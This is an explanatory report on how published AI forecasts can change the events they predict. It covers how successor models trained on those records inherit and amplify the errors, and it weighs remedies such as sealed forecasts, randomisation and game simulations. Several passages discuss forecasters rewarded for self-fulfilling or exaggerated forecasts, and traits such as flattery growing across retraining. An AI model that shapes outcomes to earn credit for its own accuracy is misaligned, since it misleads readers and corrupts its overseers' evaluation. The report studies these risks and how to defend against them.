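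An error can also grow for a while and then level off. If the banks have a 70% chance of a takeover and s is 1.1, models whose forecasts have no influence publish 72%, which is 2 points too high. With α = 0.8, the forecasts settle at 86.7%, even though sα is 0.88. The error is larger because each model exaggerates a frequency that the previous model's exaggeration had already raised.

In practice, the stretching would also vary with the forecast. A record that keeps every hit but only a quarter of the misses multiplies the odds by four, which raises a 70% forecast a lot and a 97% forecast very little. If every generation learned from such a record of the even-chance banks, forecasts that started at 90% would settle at about 96% with α = 0.8 and 84% with α = 0.2. Even with no influence, they would settle at 80%. Most of the error in this case comes from the misses left out of the record, so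 a complete record would help more than weaker influence.

Successors would also read news that their predecessors never saw. Suppose each one gives 80% of the weight to the AI record and 20% to its own research, which correctly points to 50%. With α = 0.8 and s = 1.3, the gap is then multiplied by 0.8 × 1.04, or about 0.83, so the error fades instead of growing. This requires research that is independent of the old forecasts. News that repeats them, or quotes market prices that followed them, would bring the error back.

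Growing trust could have the opposite effect. Suppose nobody stretches, but α starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to 1 with each generation, to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. Then about 29% of the original error never fades, and forecasts that began at 90% settle near 62%.

### When retraining reaches a stable point

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its use. For the even-chance banks with α = 0.8, a forecast of 50% is stable because publishing it leaves the chance of a takeover at 50%, but a forecast of 90% isn't, because publishing it makes the chance 82%, and a forecast of 82% would then fit better.

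They also explain when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always does, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β.

In this condition, ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how steeply the training penalty rises around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the penalty's gradient. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank forecasts and the Brier score, ε equals α, while γ and β both equal 2. The condition is then α < 1, and the factor is 0.8, as in the table.

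The proof requires a loss function shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A language model's training loss doesn't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that repeatedly retraining one will converge to a stable model.

A stable model can also be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model is trained on give no reason to change it. In the bank run example, depositors withdrew their money if the forecast chance of failure was 20% or more, so both 1% and 100% were stable. If a predecessor published 25% for many healthy banks, all of them would fail. Its successor would learn to publish 100%, and no later outcome would contradict that forecast. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the depositors react so abruptly that ε has no upper limit.

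A stable forecast also does not necessarily have the best score. For the takeovers, a forecast of 100% scores better than the stable forecast of 50%. Retraining on outcomes would move a developer toward the honest forecast, but publishing several models and keeping the one with the best score would move the developer toward exaggeration.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to strong influence. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on the published prediction and partly on a "stable signal" that no model affects, such as the quality of a video. The developer adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. In the notation of the bank example, this gives s = 1 / (1 + δ), so the penalty shrinks predictions instead of stretching them. If δ is large enough, retraining settles down even when α is above 1.

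However, it settles on a scaled version of the stable signal. Hardt concludes that this preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers, which may be good enough for recommending videos but not for forecasting. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.8, forecasts for banks whose true chance is 70% would settle at about 63%. They would still rank above forecasts for banks with a 50% chance, but they would be about seven percentage points too low.

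Hardt also shows how to calculate the influence from three models in a row. Without stretching, the forecasts for the banks were 90%, 82% and 75.6%, which gives

α = (75.6 − 82) / (82 − 90) = 0.8.

The part that doesn't depend on the forecast is 82 − 0.8 × 90, or 10 points. Dividing by 1 − α, or 0.2, gives the original chance of 50%. One could work this out from published forecasts alone, but only if conditions stay the same between generations. If the models stretch their forecasts by an unknown factor s, the ratio gives sα instead of α.

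The same mathematics applies to language models that train on generated text. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest comes from an unchanging source of good text, the error is multiplied by λ every generation, so it fades when λ is below 1 and stays the same when λ = 1. The error fades much more slowly if old text stays in the training set. For example, if every round adds new text equal in size to the original corpus, and half of the new text is good and half is generated, about a third of the original error remains after ten rounds. If each model trained only on the latest half-and-half mixture, about a thousandth would remain.

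The slower case is probably more realistic for successor models because the web keeps old forecasts. Finding good text that the model hasn't affected is also harder than it sounds. If a forecast helped cause a takeover, for example, adding journalists' accurate reports of it to the training data doesn't remove the forecast's influence, even though humans wrote them.

### Beliefs that return as evidence

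An error can also grow when a forecast has no effect on the event. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, noisy measurement at each step. The people also learn what the AI believes, and the AI learns what each of them believes, but the people don't talk to each other.

The people and the AI all treat the beliefs they receive as independent evidence. This is the double counting described earlier, repeated at every step. The AI's belief already includes each person's earlier measurements, so people count those measurements again when they update on the AI's belief, and the AI counts them again when it updates on theirs.

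Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 0 means ignoring the other's belief and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. One unit of confidence in the AI's belief adds λ₂ units to each person's belief. The AI then takes λ₁λ₂ units back from each of the N − 1 people. After this round trip, the original unit has become

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units, without any new evidence. If this number is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs new measurements. The earliest measurements keep a large share of the total weight forever, so everyone becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer.

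The threshold is easy to reach in a large group. With 100 people and one AI, levels of trust just above 0.1 are enough, though Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. They ran 15 simulations at each of three values. The shared belief approached the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

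The printed theorem appears to contain a notation error. It refers to the agents' private estimates, but these are plain averages of their own measurements, so they must approach the truth no matter how much anyone trusts the AI. The proof in the appendix uses the combined beliefs, and the theorem makes sense if it refers to those.

This model best fits questions that stay open for years. The estimates of a 7% and an 8.8% chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040 could pass through many rounds of commentary and training before anyone learns the answer. A question that resolves next month provides an outside check much sooner. New evidence helped in the bank example because each successor always gave its own research 20% of the weight. In the lock-in model, new evidence gets less weight as confidence in the old belief grows.

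### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. Another copy of the model played an authority that read the agents' opinions and stated a combined view. After hearing from the authority, the agents updated their opinions.

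On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg started with an average near 0.5 and clustered tightly around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the prompts described the authority as having expertise and instructed the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The instruction to take a stance could by itself have pushed opinions toward the extremes. The agents also received no new evidence, and none of the questions had a factual answer that could prove an agent wrong.

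The researchers analyzed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT through a website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If models learn people's ideas and repeat them back, variety might start falling faster when the site switches to a newly trained version. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test (p < 0.05 for each).

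Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each person's identity and habits. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

These data measure which concepts people mentioned, so they can't show that anyone came to believe something false. They also can't show that training on users' earlier messages caused the drops, because a new version might attract different people or be better at different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The analysis doesn't cover forecasts or how confident people were in them.

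### Hospital models retrained on outcomes they changed

Research on hospital models comes closer to the bank example because, in simulation, the predictions change patients' outcomes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used intensive-care records from about 31,000 hospital stays, with a death rate of about 10%. In their simulation, a model sometimes predicts that a patient will die when treatment would have saved them. A doctor who trusts it switches the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next model trains on that death as if the prediction had been right.

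The first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who would have survived. When doctors trusted it completely, this false-alarm rate kept rising over 50 updates. The AUC stayed about the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and their order hardly changed. In another test, a model trained once on the two earliest years of data did better than one researchers kept updating on the altered records.

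Lower trust in the model slowed the error's growth. Leaving patients out of later training if the model had predicted their deaths also slowed it, and worked nearly as well as removing only the altered records, which a real hospital couldn't identify.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that larger neural networks deteriorated faster when the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, because they could fit the false records more closely. At a 10% rate, size made no clear difference. Standard methods for preventing overfitting slowed the deterioration substantially.

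They also compared two ways of halving the number of altered records. In one case, the false-alarm rate was 20% but only half of the false alarms came true. In the other, the rate was 10% and all of them came true. The model held up considerably better in the first case, probably because the records of patients who survived a false alarm gave later models evidence that the prediction had been wrong. Bank directors who ignored some forecasts at random would provide similar evidence.

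The effect of keeping old data depends on whether the data contain the error. Frequent updates did more damage when the researchers discarded the hospital's old records, the earliest of which came from before the model influenced anyone. Hardt found that keeping old data makes errors fade more slowly, but the old text in Hardt's example contained the error. For forecasts, a developer would ideally keep records from before AI forecasts had many readers.

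If a model predicts a death and doctors prevent it, the record shows a dangerously ill patient who survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining on such records with data from 130,000 patients. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The share of survivors whom the model correctly rated as safe fell from 44% to 27%. Performance became fairly stable after one or two rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

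Added deaths, as well as prevented ones, may explain the decline. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. In a group of 1,000 patients with a 10% death rate, this would add about four deaths, while the warnings would prevent four or five. Deaths among patients who looked healthy are very hard to predict, so they could account for much of the lost accuracy.

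Vaid and colleagues found that a model can also spoil the data for a different model. In their simulation, a model predicted kidney injuries, and preventing some of those injuries also prevented deaths. In the worst case, a new model for predicting deaths then had an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.86. One company's forecasts could similarly distort the record another company's model learns from.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes a further problem with replacing a model. The new model learns risks that were correct while doctors were acting on the old one, and those risks change when the old one is gone. The successor in the bank example has the same problem, because its figure of 82% was correct only while the predecessor was publishing 90%.

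The effect may be smaller in practice than in these simulations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

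### Language models trained on their own output

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models exaggerate what they learn from their predecessors. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. The model then wrote training examples for the next one, and the process repeated. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

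Traits usually stayed the same or faded. When the examples were free-form documents, the closest match to web text, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth also depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples but almost disappeared with 26. With more data, another trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In the terms of the bank example, plain copying seems to give an s of about 1 or less.

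Preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and continued training from the latest model's weights. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When every round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

This matters for forecasting because training on pairs of forecasts, described earlier, can favor the bolder one. Repeating this training over several generations, each starting from the last one's weights, could push s above 1, though nobody has tested this.

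Models whose traits grew usually also became less coherent. One superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, since such a model would be obviously broken. Incoherence would protect less well against overconfident forecasts, because a forecast of 99% is as readable as one of 80%.

The experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less data than pretraining uses. Most of the traits were matters of style or attitude, which no outcomes could have corrected. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which political bias did grow over several rounds in GPT-2, a much older model, so their result may not hold for every model and trait.

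### What determines the direction

| Work | What makes the error fade | What makes it persist or grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardt | Data the model didn't affect, or a penalty on large predictions | Training only on generated text |
| Qiu and colleagues | Low mutual trust | Enough trust for repeated evidence to outgrow new evidence |
| Adam and colleagues (2020) | No full recovery, but lower trust and older records slow the growth | False alarms that come true |
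| Vaid and colleagues | No full recovery, but performance levels off | Warnings that prevent the predicted outcome |
| Roe and colleagues | Restarting from the original model, in many runs | Repeated preference training from the latest weights |

For most forecasts, the error should fade quickly. Their α is probably close to zero, so a successor with a complete record would learn the true frequency in a single generation. Widely quoted forecasts are riskier because they can have a larger α and are more likely to leave an incomplete record. Long-term forecasts are also riskier because they may go through many generations before any outcome can correct them.

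Developers could measure s without waiting for several generations. They could train a model on complete records of invented events in which forecasts of 80% came true exactly 80% of the time, then ask it for the probability of new events that were also forecast at 80%. If it gave 85%, s would be 35/30, or about 1.17, and the error would grow only if α were above 0.86. Repeating the test with some of the failed forecasts removed from the records would show how much an incomplete record adds to the stretch.

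## How to tell earned credibility from self-made credibility

Even a complete record of a model's forecasts and their outcomes can mislead a later model trained on it, because the record mixes the forecaster's predictive skill with the effects of its forecasts. A forecaster's credibility is earned if its forecasts would have been just as accurate with no readers, and self-made to the extent that they came true because people read them.

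Suppose a predecessor publishes 90% for every bank that has hired advisers to arrange a sale, and 20% for every other bank. Takeovers then happen at 82% of the banks with advisers and 26% of the rest. Two very different worlds would produce this record:

| | Only advisers matter | Only forecasts matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance with advisers and no forecast | 82% | 50% |
| Chance without advisers and no forecast | 26% | 50% |
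| Influence of the forecast (α) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Takeovers in the record | 82% and 26% | 82% and 26% |
| Takeovers if a new model publishes 60% for every bank | 82% and 26% | 58% and 58% |

Records from more banks wouldn't help distinguish earned credibility from self-made credibility, because they would fit both equally well. The difference shows up only when someone publishes different forecasts for the same kinds of bank.

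### Why ordinary records can't separate facts from forecasts

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if the same facts always produce the same forecast, data on facts, forecasts and outcomes can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the forecast without further assumptions. They compare this to fitting a regression with two perfectly correlated variables.

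The quantity they want to know is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

where X stands for the facts, Ŷ for the published forecast and Y for the outcome. In words, it is the average outcome for cases with the facts x if someone set the published forecast to ŷ, whatever the forecaster would otherwise have published. The "do" distinguishes setting a forecast from looking up past cases that happened to have it. Anyone who looks up the 20% forecasts will find only banks without advisers. To know what a 20% forecast does to a bank with advisers, someone has to publish one.

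If a successor ignores this and the influence α is constant, its extra squared error equals α² times the average squared difference between the old forecasts and the new ones. Among the even-chance banks, a 90% forecast led to takeovers 82% of the time. If a new model publishes 50% for similar banks, a successor that still expects 82% is wrong by 0.8 × 40, or 32 points, which adds about 0.10 to its expected Brier score.

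### What makes separation possible

The most dependable solution is to vary the forecasts randomly. Suppose the predecessor picks some of the banks with advisers at random and publishes 70% for them instead of 90%. Takeovers still happen at 82% of these banks if only advisers matter, but at 66% if only forecasts matter. Mendler-Dünner and her colleagues point out that some systems already add random noise to protect privacy. They also explain that others, such as lenders, won't, because randomizing predictions of default would mean charging people random interest rates, which regulators don't allow.

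AI forecasters have an easy source of randomness because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. A developer could run the prompt five times, publish one of the answers at random and keep all five on file. If single answers typically vary by 5 points, this would worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.002. But such small variation also makes the test weak. For events with roughly even chances, researchers would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an α of 0.8, and about 314,000 to have the same chance of detecting an α of 0.05.

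Separation is also possible when the forecasting rule is more complex than the world. Suppose that, without forecasts, a bank's chance of a takeover rises in a straight line with its debts, x, but the forecasts follow a curve:

forecast = cx² + dx

outcome = ax + b × forecast = (a + bd)x + bcx².

An analyst can read c and d off the forecasts, then use the curve in the outcomes to find b, the influence of the forecast, and after that a. If c is zero, the forecasts follow a straight line too, and the analyst can learn only the sum a + bd.

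This method works if the analyst knows that outcomes follow a simpler pattern than the forecasts do. That assumption is doubtful for a good language model. Its forecasts may curve because takeovers become much more common above a certain level of debt, and the analyst would then mistake the effect of the bank's finances for the influence of the forecast.

Rounded forecasts can help as well. Suppose a website labels a bank's takeover "likely" if the system's estimate is above 50% and "unlikely" otherwise. Banks at 49% and 51% are almost identical but get different labels. If takeovers happen at 40% of the banks just below the line and 48% of those just above it, the label probably caused the 8-point difference. The comparison is valid only near the line, unless the facts and the forecast have separate effects that add together.

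Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all of these conditions with US census data. One model predicted people's incomes from facts such as age, occupation and education. They then used a formula to generate new outcomes that depended partly on the model's predictions. They trained another model on 200,000 of these examples and tested it on outcomes generated with a very different set of predictions.

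When the original predictions were a linear function of the facts, the learning model attributed the outcome entirely to the predictions. It learned that the outcome was (1 + α) times the prediction, and it did worse on the new data than a model that had never seen the predictions. Adding noise to the predictions, making them nonlinear or rounding them each solved the problem. A little noise and a moderate amount of data were enough. The researchers wrote the formula for the influence themselves, so the results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real influence takes this form.

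The failed case is the one that resembles pretraining. A successor model that reads thousands of forecasts followed by matching outcomes can easily learn that outcomes follow forecasts, and may credit the forecasts for outcomes that the facts produced.

### What web text leaves out

Ordinary web text rarely contains the data these methods require. The predecessor's 80% forecast may appear in a dozen articles, but they won't list everything the predecessor had read, and nobody will have picked the number partly at random. Differences between AI systems' forecasts for the same event, such as 7% and 8.8% for the halving of respiratory infections, don't solve this, because everyone can read both forecasts and the gap may come from different research.

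Hardt's calculation from three successive models avoids the problem only if conditions stay the same throughout, which they rarely do. News reports may also quote a director who mentions the forecast, which is some evidence that it influenced the decision, though people aren't always right about why they decided something.

Mendler-Dünner and her colleagues urge anyone who collects data on social outcomes to record the predictions in use at the time. They note that benchmark datasets rarely include these predictions. Forecast archives do keep the forecasts, but they still lack a comparison group.

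### Publishing half and sealing the rest

The most direct way to create a comparison group is to publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the others until the questions resolve. In the example of the even-chance banks, 90% forecasts come true 82% of the time when published and 50% of the time when sealed. The influence is then

α = (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.8.

A large influence is easy to detect, and a small one is very hard. The table gives the number of questions needed in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level:

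| α | Gap between published and sealed | Questions needed in each half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 32 points | About 31 |
| 0.2 | 8 points | About 600 |
| 0.05 | 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | About 245,000 |

At ForecastBench's pace of 1,000 questions every two weeks, the test for α = 0.05 would take about nine months. It would take longer if many of the questions were about related events, such as several takeovers in one country.

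These figures also depend on the forecasts being 40 points too high. If the forecasts were only 10 points too high, an α of 0.05 would produce a gap of half a point, and the test would need about 157,000 questions in each half. But influence that small would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.001, so missing it would do little harm.

If a forecaster gives every event the correct probability, published and sealed forecasts come true equally often even when α is 0.8, because readers pull each event toward the probability it already had. The test therefore measures how much of a record is self-made, which is what a successor needs to know. Researchers would have to vary the forecasts to learn how much the forecaster influences events.

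Comparing how often events happen can also miss influence if some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the effects cancel. Comparing the Brier scores of published and sealed forecasts avoids this, and the difference between the two scores measures how much of the record came from influence.

In this test, a computer should choose which forecasts to seal only after they are final, so the forecaster can't be bolder with the ones it expects to publish. The company must also keep sealed forecasts out of its own trading, since its trades would move prices that other people read.

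The company can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast's file, to prove later that it didn't change a sealed forecast. The file should contain a long random string as well as the forecast. Otherwise anyone could compute the codes for all 101 whole percentages and see which one matches.

Sealing half of the forecasts makes a forecasting service much less useful. A company that forecasts a lot might prefer to seal only 10%. The test for α = 0.05 would then need about 54,500 questions in total instead of 19,600, but the company would hide about 5,450 forecasts instead of 9,800.

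Published forecasts can also affect sealed questions. If a forecast makes traders buy one bank's shares and sell another's, the second bank becomes a misleading comparison. Mendler-Dünner and her colleagues leave out such spillovers and list them as a limitation. One remedy is to seal or publish all forecasts for a country or month together, but this leaves fewer independent comparisons.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made very similar forecasts in Mantic's comparison, so sealing one system's 90% forecast might change little if the other's is widely published. Sealing one forecast would measure the effect of publishing one more, and could miss the combined effect of many similar ones.

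In a close precedent from medicine, *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a proposal to leave some patients without risk scores so that researchers can safely retrain the model on their outcomes. The paper examines the ethics of this and how it differs from a randomized trial. The same concern applies to some forecasts, such as hurricane warnings, which nobody should withhold to find out whether people would have left anyway.

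Some comparison groups exist without anyone withholding forecasts. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives the example of doctors who choose not to use a risk score that helps decide which patients should take aspirin. Their patients can serve as a hold-out set if both the patients and the doctors' habits are typical. Selecting patients because they didn't get aspirin wouldn't work, since some patients would get it even if no score existed. Similarly, a comparison group for AI forecasts could be banks whose directors never read them, rather than banks that didn't agree to a takeover, though directors who avoid AI forecasts may run unusual banks.

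### Questions beyond a forecast's reach

If forecasts can't be sealed, a developer can judge a forecaster on questions that no forecast can affect, such as rainfall, where any credit for accuracy is earned. The forecaster that gave 90% odds to banks with an even chance couldn't make similar errors about the weather come true.

A forecaster may be excellent at predicting rainfall and know nothing about takeovers, so a good score on questions that forecasts can't influence doesn't verify the rest of its record. A higher score on takeovers doesn't prove influence either, because takeovers might just be easier to predict. Comparing the two scores works best when the questions are otherwise similar. For example, takeovers that forecasts could influence can be compared with takeovers where the boards have already voted but haven't announced the result.

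A forecast can influence an outcome only if people see it, so logging who saw each forecast helps show whether it could have had an effect. A useful log would contain the time of publication, the exact number, the model version and, if possible, whether anyone involved in the decision opened the page. Privacy concerns aside, such a log would be easy to keep for the publisher's own site, but it would miss people who got the number from screenshots, broadcasts or traders.

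Even a perfect log of who read each forecast couldn't separate earned credibility from self-made credibility, because readership isn't random. Suppose events forecast at 90% happen 82% of the time when many people read the forecast and 70% of the time when few do. The forecasts may have influenced the events, or newspapers may have picked forecasts of events that were already close to happening. Logs are most valuable when a random half of the forecasts is sealed, because they can then show whether the published half reached anyone.

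### Labels, deletions and older models

Developers could also delete AI forecasts from the training text. This would stop a successor model from copying their numbers or learning to rely on them, but it would also remove useful information when the forecasts are accurate.

Deleting the forecasts also leaves their consequences in the training data. If forecasts helped cause takeovers at the banks with advisers, a successor that never saw the forecasts would still be trained on reports of the takeovers and would give the advisers all the credit. The census simulations suggest that this is sometimes the smaller error. Leaving out the predictions worked better when nothing could separate them from the facts, though keeping them was better otherwise. A developer should therefore be more reluctant to delete a record that includes sealed forecasts than one that doesn't.

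A label could record a forecast's source, its date and whether it was public before the event. Models might disregard such labels, since in the experiments on false documents they often believed claims in training despite explicit warnings. But if sealed forecasts in the corpus come true less often than published ones, a successor could learn the difference from the outcomes, without needing the label "sealed" to work as a warning. Models learned which random tags to trust in a similar way. Someone would still have to seal enough forecasts to give the corpus plenty of examples.

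Another safeguard is to use a model whose training data ends before AI forecasts became common, since it can't have learned to trust forecasts it never saw. Developers could give this model and a newer one the same news, ask both about the same events, and compare how far they follow an AI forecast. But newer models differ in many other ways, and the older model's knowledge becomes more outdated every month.

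Search can partly make up for outdated knowledge. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search date-stamped news about events after their training cutoffs, and all 12 became more accurate. But recent news also contains AI forecasts and market prices, so a developer would have to filter these out of the search results.

### Forecasts on the assumption that nobody reads them

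Maxwell suggested a simpler remedy in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. The user asks what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast and any other highly accurate forecaster, and took no action. If the answer is worrying, the user then asks what would happen after a particular action.

In the bank run example, a model with access to the accounts could answer that the bank has a 1% chance of failing if everyone ignores the forecast. That answer is honest and useful, and it doesn't depend on which of several self-fulfilling forecasts the model finds. The chance of failure may be different once depositors read the forecast, so the publisher has to state the assumption along with the number, though news reports would probably leave it out.

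Scoring is the larger problem, because once a forecast is public, nobody can observe what would have happened if everyone had ignored it. Sealed forecasts solve this because they can't influence the outcomes they are scored against. A developer could train a model on sealed questions to answer as if nobody will read the forecast, and then have it answer the same way when its forecasts will be published.

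Forecasts are easier to score when they are made separately for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a target forecast-invariant if its probability, given the condition, is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so that it has exactly one correct forecast. For example, a bank's failure given that depositors withdraw their money is forecast-invariant if the forecast affects the bank only by causing those withdrawals, but not if it also makes other banks refuse to lend.

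Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who want to know what an action causes. Alexander's example is a question posed in 2025 about whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their victory does no harm. Likewise, depositors may withdraw their money because the bank is already failing. He suggests that AI forecasters could work through many combinations of other factors, which would be too tedious for people, but says no studies show how well this works.

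### Recording a claim as something someone said

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the nonprofit LawZero, and his colleagues propose a more fundamental change to training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced their plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates what is true but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

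Before training, software would convert most text into records called communication acts. The successor would read that a named model published an 80% chance of the takeover in January, and where, rather than a bare statement that the takeover had an 80% chance. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Whether a claim is true would be a separate, hidden variable, and the system would estimate its probability from all the relevant data. For example, a flat-earth website's claim about gravity would enter the data as something the website stated in 2025, and the system could still assign the claim a probability near zero.

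This would help with copied forecasts. Ten articles that repeat the 80% figure would become ten records of people repeating it, all of which could come from one forecast. A successor that reasoned well from such records would be much less likely to count the same evidence twice.

The design also bars developers from rewarding a model, or choosing between versions of it, based on what happened after its forecasts came out. They can only add those outcomes to a larger dataset for a later training run. This removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts that Finnveden pointed out.

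A successor's training data can still include takeovers that its predecessor's forecasts helped cause. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having the model treat each published forecast as an action with effects, using the same "do" notation as above. They suggest creating toy cases in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the data. Such cases could teach a model that forecasts can influence outcomes, but not how strongly a real bank's directors react to them.

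Even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from the record alone whether the 90% forecasts caused the extra takeovers. Suppose the successor starts out thinking it equally likely that they did and that they had no effect. Both explanations predict the same 82%, so the record leaves the odds at 1 to 1. For a new bank whose 90% forecast stays sealed, the successor should answer 66%, halfway between 50% (if the forecasts caused the extra takeovers) and 82% (if they had no effect). That is better than answering 82%, but the successor would need sealed or randomized forecasts to learn which explanation is right.

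When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the design would have software outside the model choose one using explicit criteria that people can audit. For the healthy bank, the software could publish the 1% forecast instead of the 100% forecast that would start a run.

The cost and reliability are hard to judge because nobody has built the full system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion software must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also want to train the system from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio argues that developers could reuse most current training methods and roughly the same raw texts. The safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, such as trusting a self-fulfilling record.

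### Why replaying the past can't reveal influence

Forecast-Dojo, which lets models search dated news, contains 1,568 events from Polymarket and 18.8 million articles. A model receives a question as of a past date, searches only the news available by then, and makes a forecast. It forecasts again at several later dates, and the software scores each forecast immediately because the outcome is already known.

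The replay protects new forecasts from one kind of flattery. An event that resolved in April won't change because a model forecasts it in September, so a model can't improve its score by influencing the outcome. On this test, the best model had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market's historical prices. (These scores add up the errors for every possible answer, so they run higher than the yes-or-no scores elsewhere.)

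But forecasts that people read at the time may have influenced the outcomes. Suppose Forecast-Dojo included the 100 banks that each had an even chance of being taken over before a predecessor published a forecast of 90%, and that 82 of them were taken over. A new model that gave each bank the 50% chance it would have had without the forecasts would score 0.25, while one that answered 82% would get a better score of about 0.148. Training on the replay would therefore push the new model toward 82%, although this figure is wrong for any such bank without a published forecast. Rerunning the questions many times would not fix this, because the new forecasts would be scored against the same 82 takeovers.

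The selection of questions may make this worse. Ye and colleagues kept only events with steady trading and enough news coverage, which makes sense for a test of research skills, but published odds on these events also have the most readers.

Such replays can also train models. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger model's research sessions improved its score from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.771 from giving every answer the same probability. If developers train many successors this way, any influence the earlier forecasts had on the outcomes will affect those successors too.

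### Why replaying a game can

Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight, is popular with researchers because they can restart it from the same saved position and reach a different ending. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games and changed one thing, such as a civilization's government or the gold in its treasury. They then scored models' forecasts of what happened next.

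An expanded version by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, continued each of eight saved games 1,000 times. If a city falls in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its chance of falling was about 30%. A forecast of 40% is then off by about 10 percentage points, whatever happens in any single game. Nobody can observe a real bank's chance of failing, let alone what that chance would have been without the forecast.

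Researchers could measure a forecast's influence by showing it to the players in one set of continuations of a saved game and hiding it from them in another. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) provides a good template. It runs each suitable saved game twice unchanged, once with a real change and once with a placebo, which is a change that should have almost no effect. The placebo is necessary because even a trivial edit can alter the game's random numbers and change how the game unfolds.

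In a test of forecasts, the placebo could be an irrelevant message of the same length. Suppose one civilization attacks its neighbor in 300 of 1,000 games when a 70% forecast of war stays sealed, and in 420 of 1,000 when both sides read it. The influence is then (42 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.1. Researchers could narrow the margin by running more games, without waiting for a real war.

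Freeciv's built-in players follow fixed rules and can't read forecasts, so the test would need language models as players, with the forecast in their input. No study found so far has done this. The resulting α would apply only to those models in that game, and real company directors might react very differently. Still, researchers could learn which conditions strengthen a forecast's influence, such as the forecaster's reputation or the number of players who see the forecast.

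The existing game studies also give a reason not to rely on models' own estimates of their influence. In one test, Lee, Merrill and colleagues told models a fact about what happened later in a game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, models revised their forecasts in the right direction at least 86% of the time, but they misjudged how much to change them so badly that their average score didn't improve.

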